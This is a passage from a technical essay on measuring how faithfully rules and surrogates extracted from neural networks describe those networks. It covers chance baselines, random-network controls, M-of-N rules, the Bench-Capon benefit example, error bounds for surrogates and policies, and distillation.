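Craven and Shavlik trained C4.5 trees on the true labels, but reported how accurate those trees were and not how often they agreed with the network. The limits above still cap how often they could have agreed. On heart disease, the C4.5 tree was 71.0% accurate and the network 84.5%, so they agreed on at most 86.5% of the test examples. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 94.1%, so it must describe the network better than the C4.5 tree does, though some of that lead may come from TREPAN's m-of-n tests rather than the labels it was trained on. On the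 other three data sets, the limits are 93.8%, 96.2% and 97.0%, all above TREPAN's scores, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the extracted trees matched the networks any better than the C4.5 trees did.

For the second control, we train another network on the same data from a different random starting point, extract rules from it, and score those rules against the first network. These rules reflect what the data and the training method tend to produce, but contain nothing specific to the first network. If they match the first network as well as its own rules do, its own rules describe what networks of this kind learn from this data. Such a description may be all the reader wants, but it would not help find a quirk of one particular network.

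This control is likely to be demanding, because separately trained networks often fail on the same inputs. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image classifiers on 160 line drawings. The highest error consistency, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and depth (121 and 18 layers). On 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the error consistency between the standard ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network, was 0.711, while pairs of people averaged 0.331. These figures may overstate how similar the networks' labels were, because error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. There were 16 possible answers, and both networks were wrong on more than 80% of the mixed pictures.

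CAPA doesn't have that weakness, and it gives similar results. Goel and colleagues took 130 language models from a public leaderboard and divided them into five groups by accuracy. They then compared each model with those from other developers in its group, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for accuracy. A second network trained on exactly the same data would probably be more similar still. So the better a network does its task, the less we should be impressed when extracted rules reproduce some of its mistakes.

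### Rules from an untrained network

The third control uses a network of the same design with random weights. We extract rules from it and score them against that untrained network. If they score about as high as the rules from the trained network, the trained network's score can't be evidence that training put those rules into it.

Rules may describe an untrained network accurately, since it is still a function. The control tests whether the rules capture what the network has learned, which is a stronger claim than that the two agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure here, because an untrained classifier may give nearly every input the same label, and a constant rule would then match it almost perfectly.

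Researchers have developed this control furthest for methods that interpret a network's internal activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people when its brain scans were analysed in a standard way. The test runs the whole method on B randomised networks, counts how many score at least as high as the real one, adds 1, and divides by B + 1 to get a p-value. If three out of 100 randomised networks score that high, the p-value is 4/101, or about 4%. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 5% if none of them scores as high as the real one.

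The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. On 1,000 film reviews, probes at every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing at identifying positive or negative sentiment. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

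In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. The R² was about 0.45 for the word vectors that enter the first layer, and about 0.38 after those vectors had passed through layers with random weights. Comparing scores with zero would have credited the layers with information that was already in their input. The trained layers eventually scored clearly higher than the random ones, so it is possible to pass this control.

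*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to rule extraction. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. A language model describes each feature in words, and the score measures how well that description predicts where the feature is active, which makes it a kind of proxy accuracy for a single feature. The study compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with several randomised versions and with a version that received random noise in place of word vectors.

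In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the noise version were near chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in small models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer language models and on chess found clear differences. Another measure also separated the two versions, because features from randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The descriptions of the random features may well have been accurate, but they described something simple that existed before training.

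One can also randomise the explanation and leave the network alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on real language models but kept some of the autoencoders' parameters at or near their random starting values. These restricted versions scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), isolating known concepts (0.69 compared with 0.72) and making targeted edits to the model (0.73 compared with 0.72). In the loosest version, training could still move the features some way from their random starting points, so not all of that performance came from chance. For a decision tree, the equivalent test is to choose the tree's tests at random and fit only the labels at the leaves. If that tree matches the network nearly as well as the extracted one, the conditions in the extracted rules deserve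 little attention.

### Controls in rule-extraction papers

Rule-extraction papers seem to use few of these controls. When they include a tree trained on the true labels, they tend to use it to compare accuracy. *Concept Tree* (2019), for example, cites TREPAN as having good fidelity and higher accuracy than a directly trained tree, but gives no baseline for the fidelity. The DFKI catalogue's entry on surrogate fidelity draws on more than 30 papers, but the only correction it offers for easy baselines is per-class agreement. It lists no chance-adjusted score or control rule set.

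Some proposed standards also lack a baseline. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) scores a three-level decision tree by its raw agreement with the model. For numerical outputs, it divides each error by the larger of the tree's and the model's outputs, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. If a network's outputs all lie between 95 and 105, a rule that always outputs 100 scores at least 0.95. The R² of that rule would be zero or less, because R² compares a rule's errors with those from always predicting the network's mean output.

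The choice of networks also matters. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) argues that the way recurrent networks are trained biases any experiment that evaluates automata extracted from them. For example, if a network has learned a simple automaton almost perfectly, a method that favours simple automata may recover it with little information from the network. Learning an automaton directly from the training data would show how much of that information was needed.

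*From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, workshop paper, July 2026) extracts rules from networks for two medical tasks. It defines fidelity as raw agreement but gives no figure for it, and it uses none of the three controls. It reports task accuracies of 94% for the network and 89% for the full rule set on breast cancer, and 77% and 72% on diabetes. Because both tasks have two classes, these accuracies mean that agreement must lie between 83% and 95% on breast cancer and between 49% and 95% on diabetes. The diabetes rules could therefore disagree with the network on about half the patients, even though they are only five points less accurate.

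## Can a network do its task well while rules match it poorly, or badly while rules match it well?

Both happen, because proxy accuracy is calculated without the correct answers. If we change what counts as correct, the network's task accuracy changes, but its agreement with the rules stays the same.

Two small example networks each have ten true-or-false inputs, with all combinations equally likely. The first copies its first input, x1, to its output. The second outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are true. It can do this with ten hidden units. Unit k switches on when at least k inputs are true, and the output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones.

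A decision tree of at most 15 tests, each checking one input, can describe the copying network perfectly with a single test. Within the same limit, a tree agrees with the odd-count network on less than 51% of cases, because a branch that leaves even one input untested covers as many odd cases as even ones. Testing all ten inputs on every branch would take 1,023 tests.

| Network | Task | Network's task accuracy | Tree's proxy accuracy |
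|---|---|---|---|
| Copies x1 | Is x1 true? | 100% | 100% |
| Odd count | Is the count odd? | 100% | about 50% |
| Copies x1 | Is the count odd? | 50% | 100% |
| Odd count | Is x1 true? | 50% | about 50% |

Craven and Shavlik's trained voting network is an example of the first row, with both scores above 90%. Misunderstandings come from the second and third rows.

### Why rules can fail to match a good network

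The tree fails to match the odd-count network partly because its size is limited and partly because each of its tests can look at only one input. A tree whose tests could count true inputs, as TREPAN's can, would match the network exactly with ten tests of the form "at least k of the ten inputs are true".

M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N conditions to hold, also have limits because they count every condition equally. In Craven's five-input network, x1 has a larger weight than the other inputs. The closest M-of-N rule requires three of these four conditions: x1 is true, x2 is true, x3 is true, x5 is false. It is wrong for the 2 of 32 input combinations (6.25%) in which x1 is false and the other three conditions hold. No single M-of-N rule, however long, has a lower error.

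In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) measured how well M-of-N rules can describe trained networks. They extracted a separate rule for each unit, in terms of the units that feed into it. Since activations are numbers, they first chose the threshold for the unit that gives the most information about the network's final label. For each input, they then chose the threshold that gives the most information about whether the unit is above its own threshold. If an input has a negative weight, its condition in the rule is that it is below its threshold.

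The search sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every M-of-N rule built from the first N. For a unit with 25 inputs, it tries 327 rules instead of more than 400 million. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, proves that this search finds the most accurate M-of-N rule for a unit with true-or-false inputs if all input combinations are equally likely. Images don't meet that condition because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the search may miss a better rule.

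The search returns the rule with the lowest value of

L = E + βC,

where E is the rule's proxy error for that unit, C is its complexity and β sets the price of complexity. To get C, write the rule out as a list of alternatives. A 3-of-6 rule has 20 alternatives with three conditions each, or 60 conditions. The longest M-of-N rule for 25 inputs would have about 68 million. C is the logarithm of the first number divided by the logarithm of the second, which is 0.227.

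Odense gives the results for one unit in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The last column follows from the formula.

| Rule | Proxy error | Complexity | Wins when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 6.1% | 0.227 | below 0.18 |
| 2-of-4 | 7.7% | 0.138 | 0.18 to 0.59 |
| 2-of-3 | 10.0% | 0.099 | 0.59 to 2.3 |
| 1-of-1 | 33.0% | 0 | above 2.3 |

Cutting the rule from six inputs to three adds about four points of error, and cutting it to one adds another 23. The size limit therefore matters a great deal for short rules but seems to matter very little for longer ones, since the search had 25 inputs available and used only six. The remaining 6.1% error comes from the rule language, the thresholds or the search order.

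Some of this error seems to come from the rule language and the search. For the first layer of a small network that rates used cars, the M-of-N search reached 90.3% agreement. CORELS, a slow method that finds the best rule list for a given complexity penalty, reached 93.4% at about the same complexity. Its richer language and exact search thus removed roughly a third of the disagreements.

### Some layers are much easier to describe than others

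Odense and d'Avila Garcez also extracted rules from every layer of convolutional networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, which scan the image for small patterns, a layer of 128 units, and an output layer with one unit per digit. In a version with the tanh activation function, which levels off for large inputs, rules for hidden units had an error of 6.6% at a complexity of 0.18 and 8.4% at 0.048. The layer of 128 units was harder to describe than the two before it. In the output layer of a digit network, simple rules with a complexity of 0.06 had an error of only 1.3%. The used-car network was similar, with agreement rising from 90.3% in the first hidden layer to 98.6% in the second and 99.7% at the output.

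The output-layer scores need to be compared with a baseline because each rule covers only one label. A rule that never labels a picture as a 7 agrees with the digit network about 90% of the time. For a network that recognises 40 people, a rule that never identifies a particular person would agree about 97.5% of the time if all 40 are equally common. The reported 98.7% for digits is still a large improvement on its baseline. The 99.9% for faces is a smaller improvement than it looks, though it removes most of the disagreements.

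These scores also don't show how well the rules describe the whole network. The researchers gave each layer's rules the network's own values from the previous layer, so errors couldn't accumulate as they would in a chain of rules from pixels to label. Even within one layer, if 128 rules each had a 1% error and erred independently, all of them would be right on only 28% of inputs.

The output layer is easier to match with rules because its inputs are closer to the concepts that separate the labels. For one of the 40 people, a 3-of-5 rule matched the face network on every picture, although 256 hidden units feed the output. Odense compares this to defining a circle, which is simple if you already know what a semicircle is and hopeless if you have only pixels. But each of the five conditions has a form like "hidden unit 71 is above its threshold", so someone still has to find out what unit 71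 responds to.

Training also affects how well rules match a network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained the hidden layers of one digit network as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels, and then trained the output layer separately. The hidden units were generally easier to describe with rules than those of the other networks, but no rule of any complexity described the output layer accurately. The design and the rule language were the same as before, so the difference must lie in what the hidden units had learned to represent.

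### Networks that are easy to describe because they do very little

To illustrate their error formula, Odense and d'Avila Garcez use a unit with two true-or-false inputs, weights of 1 and −0.5, and a bias of 1. The total is never below 0.5, so the unit is always on. They score the rule "x1 is true or x2 is false", which is wrong for one of the four input combinations. Their search also includes two rules with no conditions, "always true" and "always false". For this unit, "always true" has zero error and zero complexity, so its loss is zero for any β.

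A rule can match a whole network perfectly even when the network does its task badly. If only 10% of cases are positive, a network in early training may label everything negative. Its task accuracy is 90%, but it finds none of the positives. The single rule "label every case negative" describes it with zero proxy error on any test distribution. The rule is useful because it makes the failure obvious.

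Using proxy accuracy to choose between networks can select the worse one. Suppose that a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the network during training) has a task accuracy of 98%, and that a rule set of the permitted size matches it on 95% of inputs. Choosing the checkpoint with the higher proxy accuracy would mean keeping the earlier, useless one. Rewarding agreement with a small rule set during training creates the same problem, because the easiest way to increase that agreement is for the network to compute something simpler.

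Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve this problem. When a network and a rule always give the same constant output, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so Cohen's kappa is 0/0. It is better to compare proxy accuracy only between networks with similar task accuracy, and to report how well the best constant rule matches each network. For example, a finding that tanh networks are easier to describe than others is little help in choosing a network unless their task accuracies are also reported.

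### High accuracy without the intended conditions

Between the useless network and the good one is a network that scores well without having learned what its designers intended. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, built an artificial legal problem to look for this. Pensioners can claim a fictional benefit for visiting a spouse in hospital if they meet six conditions:

1. They are of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
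2. They have paid at least four of their last five contributions.
3. They are married to the patient.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. Their capital is at most £3,000.
6. They live near the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and far from it if an out-patient. (The dividing line is 50 miles.)

Twelve inputs carry this information, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. He generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. He made each ineligible case fail one chosen condition and drew its other values at random, so most of these cases failed several conditions. Networks with one, two and three hidden layers correctly classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases.

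He then varied the distance and patient type while keeping the other conditions satisfied. All three networks gave an output close to 1 throughout, as if condition 6 were always met. When he varied age and sex, two networks again gave an output close to 1 throughout, and the third network's threshold for pension age was far too low. On cases that failed exactly one condition, accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

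Bench-Capon attributes the high scores to overlapping failures, since a case that fails one condition usually fails others too. If each condition fails half the time by chance, a case chosen to fail on distance will satisfy conditions 2 to 5 only one time in 16. Judging by those four conditions alone would misclassify about 25 of 2,400 cases, an accuracy of 99%. The true accuracy may be even higher. In a later replication, where a random case satisfies the contribution condition 19% of the time and the capital condition 30%, the four conditions alone give an accuracy of 99.8%.

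Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) report that replication in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. They repeated each experiment 50 times, built separate test sets for conditions 1 and 6, and added a larger training set. In "single-failure" cases, every ineligible person fails exactly one condition. The table shows average task accuracy for networks with one hidden layer.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex (condition 1) | Distance and patient type (condition 6) |
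|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

With 2,400 training cases, a network trained on ordinary data scored better on the ordinary test than one trained on single-failure cases, but it learned the conditions much less well. Training on twenty times as much ordinary data still taught the conditions less well than training on 2,400 single-failure cases.

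The networks had not learned even four of the six conditions exactly. Exact knowledge of four would give 83.3% on the single-failure test, but accuracy in the first row is 72.4%. *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis by Rijsbosch, reports another replication with a test set for each condition. Accuracy on conditions 2 to 5 was between 77% and 89%, so the networks had learned none of the six properly. Using deeper networks and removing the irrelevant inputs helped only a little. Rijsbosch found the same pattern in a second problem modelled on Dutch childcare benefits, where a network scored 98.6% on ordinary cases and 62.9% on a condition about nationality and residence permits.

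The last column of the table also shows that proxy accuracy can be higher for the worse network. Half of those test cases are eligible. Rijsbosch's plot for a network trained on ordinary cases is a flat line at 1, so the rule "eligible" matches such a network almost perfectly. The network in the bottom row is right on 97.2% of the cases, so it labels at most 52.8% of them eligible, and the same rule matches it on no more than that.

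### What accurate rules would show

If an extraction method accurately described one of the poorly trained networks, the rules would contain no working condition on distance or patient type, and the pension age would be missing or wrong. An official who knew the regulations would notice these faults at once, though the 99% accuracy figure gave no reason to suspect them.

A high proxy score on ordinary cases wouldn't guarantee that the rules describe the network accurately. The regulations themselves match the network on 99% of ordinary cases, which is the network's task accuracy. Deleting condition 6 from the regulations would change the answer in only a small fraction of these cases, too few for the test to show which version describes the network. On the cases that vary only distance and patient type, the full regulations match the network half the time, and the version without condition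 6 matches it almost always. Adding condition 6 back to the extracted rules would make them better at deciding claims but worse at describing the network.

A condition can also be missing from the extracted rules because the rule language can't express it. No single M-of-N rule can express condition 6. The closest one requires both "in-patient" and "under 50 miles", so it rejects out-patients' visitors who live far away. Even if a network had learned the condition perfectly, this rule would match it on only 75% of the cases. So an M-of-N rule without a proper distance condition is weak evidence that the network lacks one. Running the network on cases that vary only distance and patient type shows directly whether it has learned the condition.

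Lists of important inputs are less informative than rules here. Rijsbosch applied SHAP, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, and it correctly showed that the welfare network ignored distance and patient type. In the childcare problem, SHAP showed that every relevant input had some influence, although the network had learned several conditions badly. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) likewise conclude in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* that SHAP and LIME cannot fully expose unsound reasoning. An input can influence the output even if the network has learned the wrong threshold or failed to learn how inputs combine, whereas a rule would have to state both the threshold and the combination.

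Even with accurate rules, a reader can see the fault only if they know which conditions should be there. Bench-Capon could see that two conditions were missing because he had written all six. In most real applications nobody has such a list, so a rule set with four plausible conditions would look complete.

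## Can rules match a network closely and do its task badly, or match it loosely and do the task better?

Both can happen. When rules and a network disagree on an input, the rules may have introduced a mistake or corrected one of the network's, and both count as proxy error. On the promoter data, Craven and Shavlik's tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of test examples, and the tree was right in about two fifths of those cases.

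For class labels, the earlier limits on agreement imply that the rules' task accuracy differs from the network's by at most the proxy error. For example, if rules agree with a 90% accurate network on 96% of inputs, the proxy error is 4%, so the rules are between 86% and 94% accurate.

### How errors combine when outputs are numbers

For an input x with true value y, the rules' error has two parts:

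r(x) − y = (r(x) − f(x)) + (f(x) − y).

The first part is the gap between rules and network, and the second is the network's own error. Take the root-mean-square (RMS) size of each over a test set, which is the square root of the mean squared error. Call it P for the gap, E_f for the network's error and E_r for the rules' error. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

E_r² = P² + E_f² + 2C,

where C is the average product of the two parts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C lies between −P × E_f and P × E_f, so

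|E_f − P| ≤ E_r ≤ E_f + P.

The rules' task error is at most the network's task error plus the proxy error, provided that all three come from the same inputs.

Both limits are attainable. In the earlier example, the network outputs 10, 20, 30 and 40 while the rules output 12, 18, 33 and 37. The RMS proxy error is 2.55 and the R² between rules and network is 0.948, whatever the true values are. Here are two possibilities:

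| True values | Network's RMS error | Rules' RMS error |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 16, 36, 34 | 5.10 | 2.55 |
| 6, 24, 24, 46 | 5.10 | 7.65 |

The rules have half the network's error in the top row, where they are closer to the truth every time they differ from the network, and one and a half times its error in the bottom row, where they are further from the truth every time.

### A close match with poor predictions

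In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) looked for this effect in trained networks. He compared a neural network with two linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. He fitted one, the surrogate, to the network's outputs and the other, the baseline, to the true values. He measured fidelity with a "linearity score", the R² between the surrogate and the network. A score near 1 means the network's output is almost a linear function of its inputs.

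As a check, the network had to learn a synthetic task, y = x sin x plus some noise, for x between −4 and 4. This curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and explains none of the variation in y. The network reached an R² of 0.98, while the linearity score and the R² of both linear models were about −0.01.

The second task was to predict medical insurance costs. The linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate matched the network closely, but it predicted the costs worse than either of the other models.

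| Model | R² on the true costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear baseline | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.67 |

A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 can still be much less accurate than the network, because R² measures squared errors. The surrogate's RMS distance from the network is √0.08, or 28% of the spread (standard deviation) of the network's outputs. The network's own RMS error is √0.13, or 36% of the spread of the true costs. If the two spreads are about equal, the surrogate's error could be as large as the sum of these errors, 64% of the spread, which gives an R² of 0.59. The observed R² of 0.67 is above this minimum.

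The surrogate's loss to the baseline is unsurprising, because least squares gives the linear formula with the smallest squared error on the data used for fitting. On that data, a surrogate can at best tie. The size of the gap is harder to explain. If we fit and score both linear models on the same inputs, the surrogate's shortfall in R² equals the part of the network's error that a linear formula could have predicted. The shortfall is 0.11 and the network's whole error is 0.13, so adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training would not normally leave such an easy improvement unused. Differences between training and test data may account for some of the gap, and Eshbaugh gives no measure of spread for these figures.

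The third task was to predict house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of homes by income and tested them on that group and on the two groups he had left out. Eshbaugh (2026), in *Faithful to What?*, a workshop poster on the same work, gives these results:

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's RMS error | Surrogate's RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
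| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Top 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same in the middle and top groups, but the surrogate was clearly worse than the network in the middle group and slightly better in the top one, where the network's error had grown far more than the surrogate's.

Eshbaugh calls the surrogates in these two groups high-fidelity, a generous label for a model that misses about a third of the variance in the network's outputs. His 2025 paper reports a network error of 0.927 ± 0.069 in the top group, so the surrogate's lead of 0.086 is not much larger than the uncertainty. The experiments cover only three tasks and networks with one or two hidden layers, and they use linear formulas rather than rule sets. But the inequality holds for any surrogate, so rule sets can behave the same way, though how often they do is an open question.

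### When each decision changes the next input

When a network controls something, a wrong answer on one input can affect the next, which was not true of the earlier cases. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its policy is the function that maps the current state to an action. If extracted rules replace the network and give a different action, the system may reach a state that the network would never have entered. The rules may fit badly there, which makes further mistakes more likely.

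Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that because of this compounding, the bound on the imitator's extra cost grows with the square of the number of steps. If the rules disagree with the network at a rate ε on the states that the network visits, and each step can cost at most 1, the extra cost over T steps is at most

ε × T².

One factor of T appears because a mistake is possible at each of T steps, and the other because a single mistake can spoil up to T steps. With 1% disagreement and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. That is the most any policy could lose in 100 steps, so 99% proxy accuracy guarantees nothing about performance. With ten steps, the bound would be 1, out of a possible loss of 10.

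The bound describes the worst case. Suppose instead that the rules have an independent 1% chance of disagreeing with the network at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is 63%. If the first disagreement ruins that step and every later one, the rules lose about 37 steps on average, compared with one if each disagreement ruins only its own step. The disagreement rate is the same in both cases, and which case is closer to the truth depends only on the task.

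One remedy is to measure agreement on the states that the rules reach as well as those that the network reaches. The DAgger algorithm applies the same idea during extraction by running the current rules, having the network label the states they reach, adding those examples to the data and fitting the rules again.

### Weighting disagreements by their cost

Even on the right states, a count of disagreements weights harmless and disastrous ones equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example in which the count ranks two policies in the wrong order. A long corridor has a prize of 300 behind a side door near the left end and a prize of just under 300 at the right end. The network walks left from the start and takes the side door, and it would do the same from almost anywhere to the right of the start.

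A rule that always goes left agrees with the network on 99 of its 100 decisions, but following it leads past the door and earns nothing. A rule that always goes right earns almost the full 300, despite disagreeing with the network on 99 of its 100 decisions.

Their method, VIPER, extracts decision trees and weights each state by what a mistake there would cost. Let V(s) be the total future reward if the network acts from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the total if someone takes action a first and the network acts after that. Choosing a instead of the network's action then costs

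V(s) − Q(s, a).

Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over the states the rules visit equals the network's reward minus the rules' reward. Ordinary proxy error replaces every nonzero loss with 1.

VIPER collects states in the same way as DAgger. Before fitting each tree, it resamples them in proportion to V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), which is the expected return lost by taking the worst available action. States where the choice of action hardly matters therefore rarely appear in the data, and the tree's tests are used on the critical ones. This made the trees much smaller on the Atari game Pong. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is perfect.

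| Score in Pong | VIPER | DAgger, counting every disagreement equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

On cart-pole, where the controller must balance a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single test earned the maximum reward, as the network did. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

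These results measure how well the trees do the task, because Bastani and colleagues wanted controllers whose safety they could prove. They report no agreement rates. A tree with one test can balance the pole as well as the network, but it's unlikely to choose the same action in every state. In a simplified version of Pong, the tree and the network both played perfectly in the test games, but they didn't always act alike. A formal check found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball, though the network didn't fail from there.

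### Two recent studies of extracted policies

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) report both agreement with the network and reward. They trained networks to play the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner, then approximated each network with a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression. In MsPacman, a logistic regression matched its network's action in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree matched its network's action in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the network.

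The study is weak evidence about how often this happens. Qian and Zhao fitted the surrogates to very few examples, 36 for MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner, all from states where the choice between two actions seemed close. They don't report how often the most common action alone would match each network, so 82.9% agreement may be less impressive than it looks. But the two results show that a surrogate with much higher agreement than another can still play worse relative to its network.

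Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, rewrites policies as programs in Prolog, a language in which a program is a list of logical rules. The preprint includes a version of the compounding bound for tasks in which later rewards count for less. If each step reduces the weight of a reward by a factor γ, and rewards lie between −M and M, the loss is at most

2Mε / (1 − γ)².

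With γ = 0.99, M = 1 and 1% disagreement, this bound is 200. Total reward can only range from −100 to 100, so it guarantees nothing either.

Garrido-Merchán then replaces the worst-case loss with the actual loss from the program's action in each state where it disagrees with the network, much as VIPER does. He tested this on a task in which an agent must find a key and open a door. The task has only 16,944 reachable states, so he could calculate everything exactly. The new bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter and gave a useful guarantee in all 15 runs. So when the network's value estimates are available, weighting disagreements by their loss is far more informative about how the rules will perform than the disagreement rate.

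### Rules that outperform their network

Extracted rules sometimes do the task better than the network they came from. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik reported this for recognising promoters in DNA and for finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out. They began with rules from biologists, built a network that computed those rules, trained it on examples and then extracted new rules.

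The NofM extraction method simplifies each unit by grouping inputs with similar weights, giving every input in a group the group's average weight, and removing groups that make no difference. In one example, a unit has three inputs with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1, and it switches on when the weights of its true inputs total more than 10.9. One large weight plus all four small ones gives only 10.5, while two large ones give 12.2. The small weights therefore never matter, and the unit becomes the rule "at least 2 of these 3 inputs are true". The method also retrains the units' thresholds before it writes out the rules.

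The rules were at least as accurate as the networks on test examples. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the networks had overfitted the training examples and that the simplification removed some of this overfitting. Two observations support this. The gap between training and test accuracy was smaller for the rules than for the networks. Also, the rules had been significantly more accurate on both problems in earlier runs. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules hardly changed, and the difference was no longer significant.

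If the explanation is right, the rules did the task better than the networks because they left out the networks' overfitted details. Those details were faults, but they were part of each network's behaviour, so a complete description would have included them.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, found a larger advantage using formulas instead of rules. They trained a graph network, which passes messages between connected objects, on a simulation of dark matter. The network predicted how much denser than average the matter is around each halo, a clump of dark matter. They then used symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas, to find expressions that reproduce the network's internal functions. The resulting formula adds up contributions from nearby halos, where closer and more massive halos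 contribute more.

To test the formula on unfamiliar cases, they withheld the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula from that network. This formula had the same form as the first. The table shows the average absolute errors.

| | Halos used for training | Withheld halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was worse on the training halos and much better on the withheld ones. However, Cranmer and colleagues had refitted its constants to the true densities, so only its form came from the network. The inequality for RMS errors also holds for average absolute errors, so the formula's predictions on the withheld halos must differ from the network's by an average of at least 0.142 − 0.0892, or about 0.053, which is more than a third of the network's error. The formula is therefore a poor description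 of what this network does with dense halos, though it may describe dark matter well.

Extracted policies can also outperform their networks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned far less reward than the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but considerably more on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. The paper suggests that the LunarLander network may have been overfitted.

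Garrido-Merchán aims to outperform the network. After extracting a program, his method tries changes to it and keeps only those that increase its reward. When he had stopped the network's training early, the edited program got more reward than the network in all 15 runs. Some of that lead may come from removing randomness, since the network sampled its actions while the program always makes the same choice in the same situation. Because the edits are not selected for agreement with the network, the original program's proxy accuracy does not apply to the edited one.

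### Students that improve by failing to copy

Distillation allows a cleaner test because the student network can have the same design as its teacher, so it could in principle match the teacher perfectly. A rule set, by contrast, may fail to match a network because it is too small or its language is too limited.

Stanton and colleagues trained such students to copy ResNet-56, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The students learned from the teacher's outputs, without the true labels. When trained on a limited number of pictures, they were more accurate than the teacher on test data, although they often disagreed with it. Adding artificial pictures to their training set raised agreement and lowered accuracy. A perfect copy would have had the same accuracy as the teacher, so the students could only improve on it by copying it imperfectly.

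An easier task produced the opposite result. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, and it reached a test accuracy of 84% to 86%. Given enough examples, a student network of the same design, trained to copy it, agreed with it on more than 99% of test images, so the student was also wrong on about 15% of them.

Better agreement can also improve the student's accuracy if the teacher is much better than the student would be alone. When the teacher averaged the predictions of three ResNet-56 networks, adding pictures raised the student's agreement and slightly raised its accuracy. But even with a strong teacher made of five networks, the ways of altering the training pictures that produced the most accurate students did not produce the closest agreement.

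*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a similar result for language models. Distillation made the students' responses more like the teacher's, but the correlation between this similarity and the students' performance was weak and not statistically significant. The study compared the wording and meaning of responses, which is a much looser standard than matching labels.

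### Why better rules are worse descriptions

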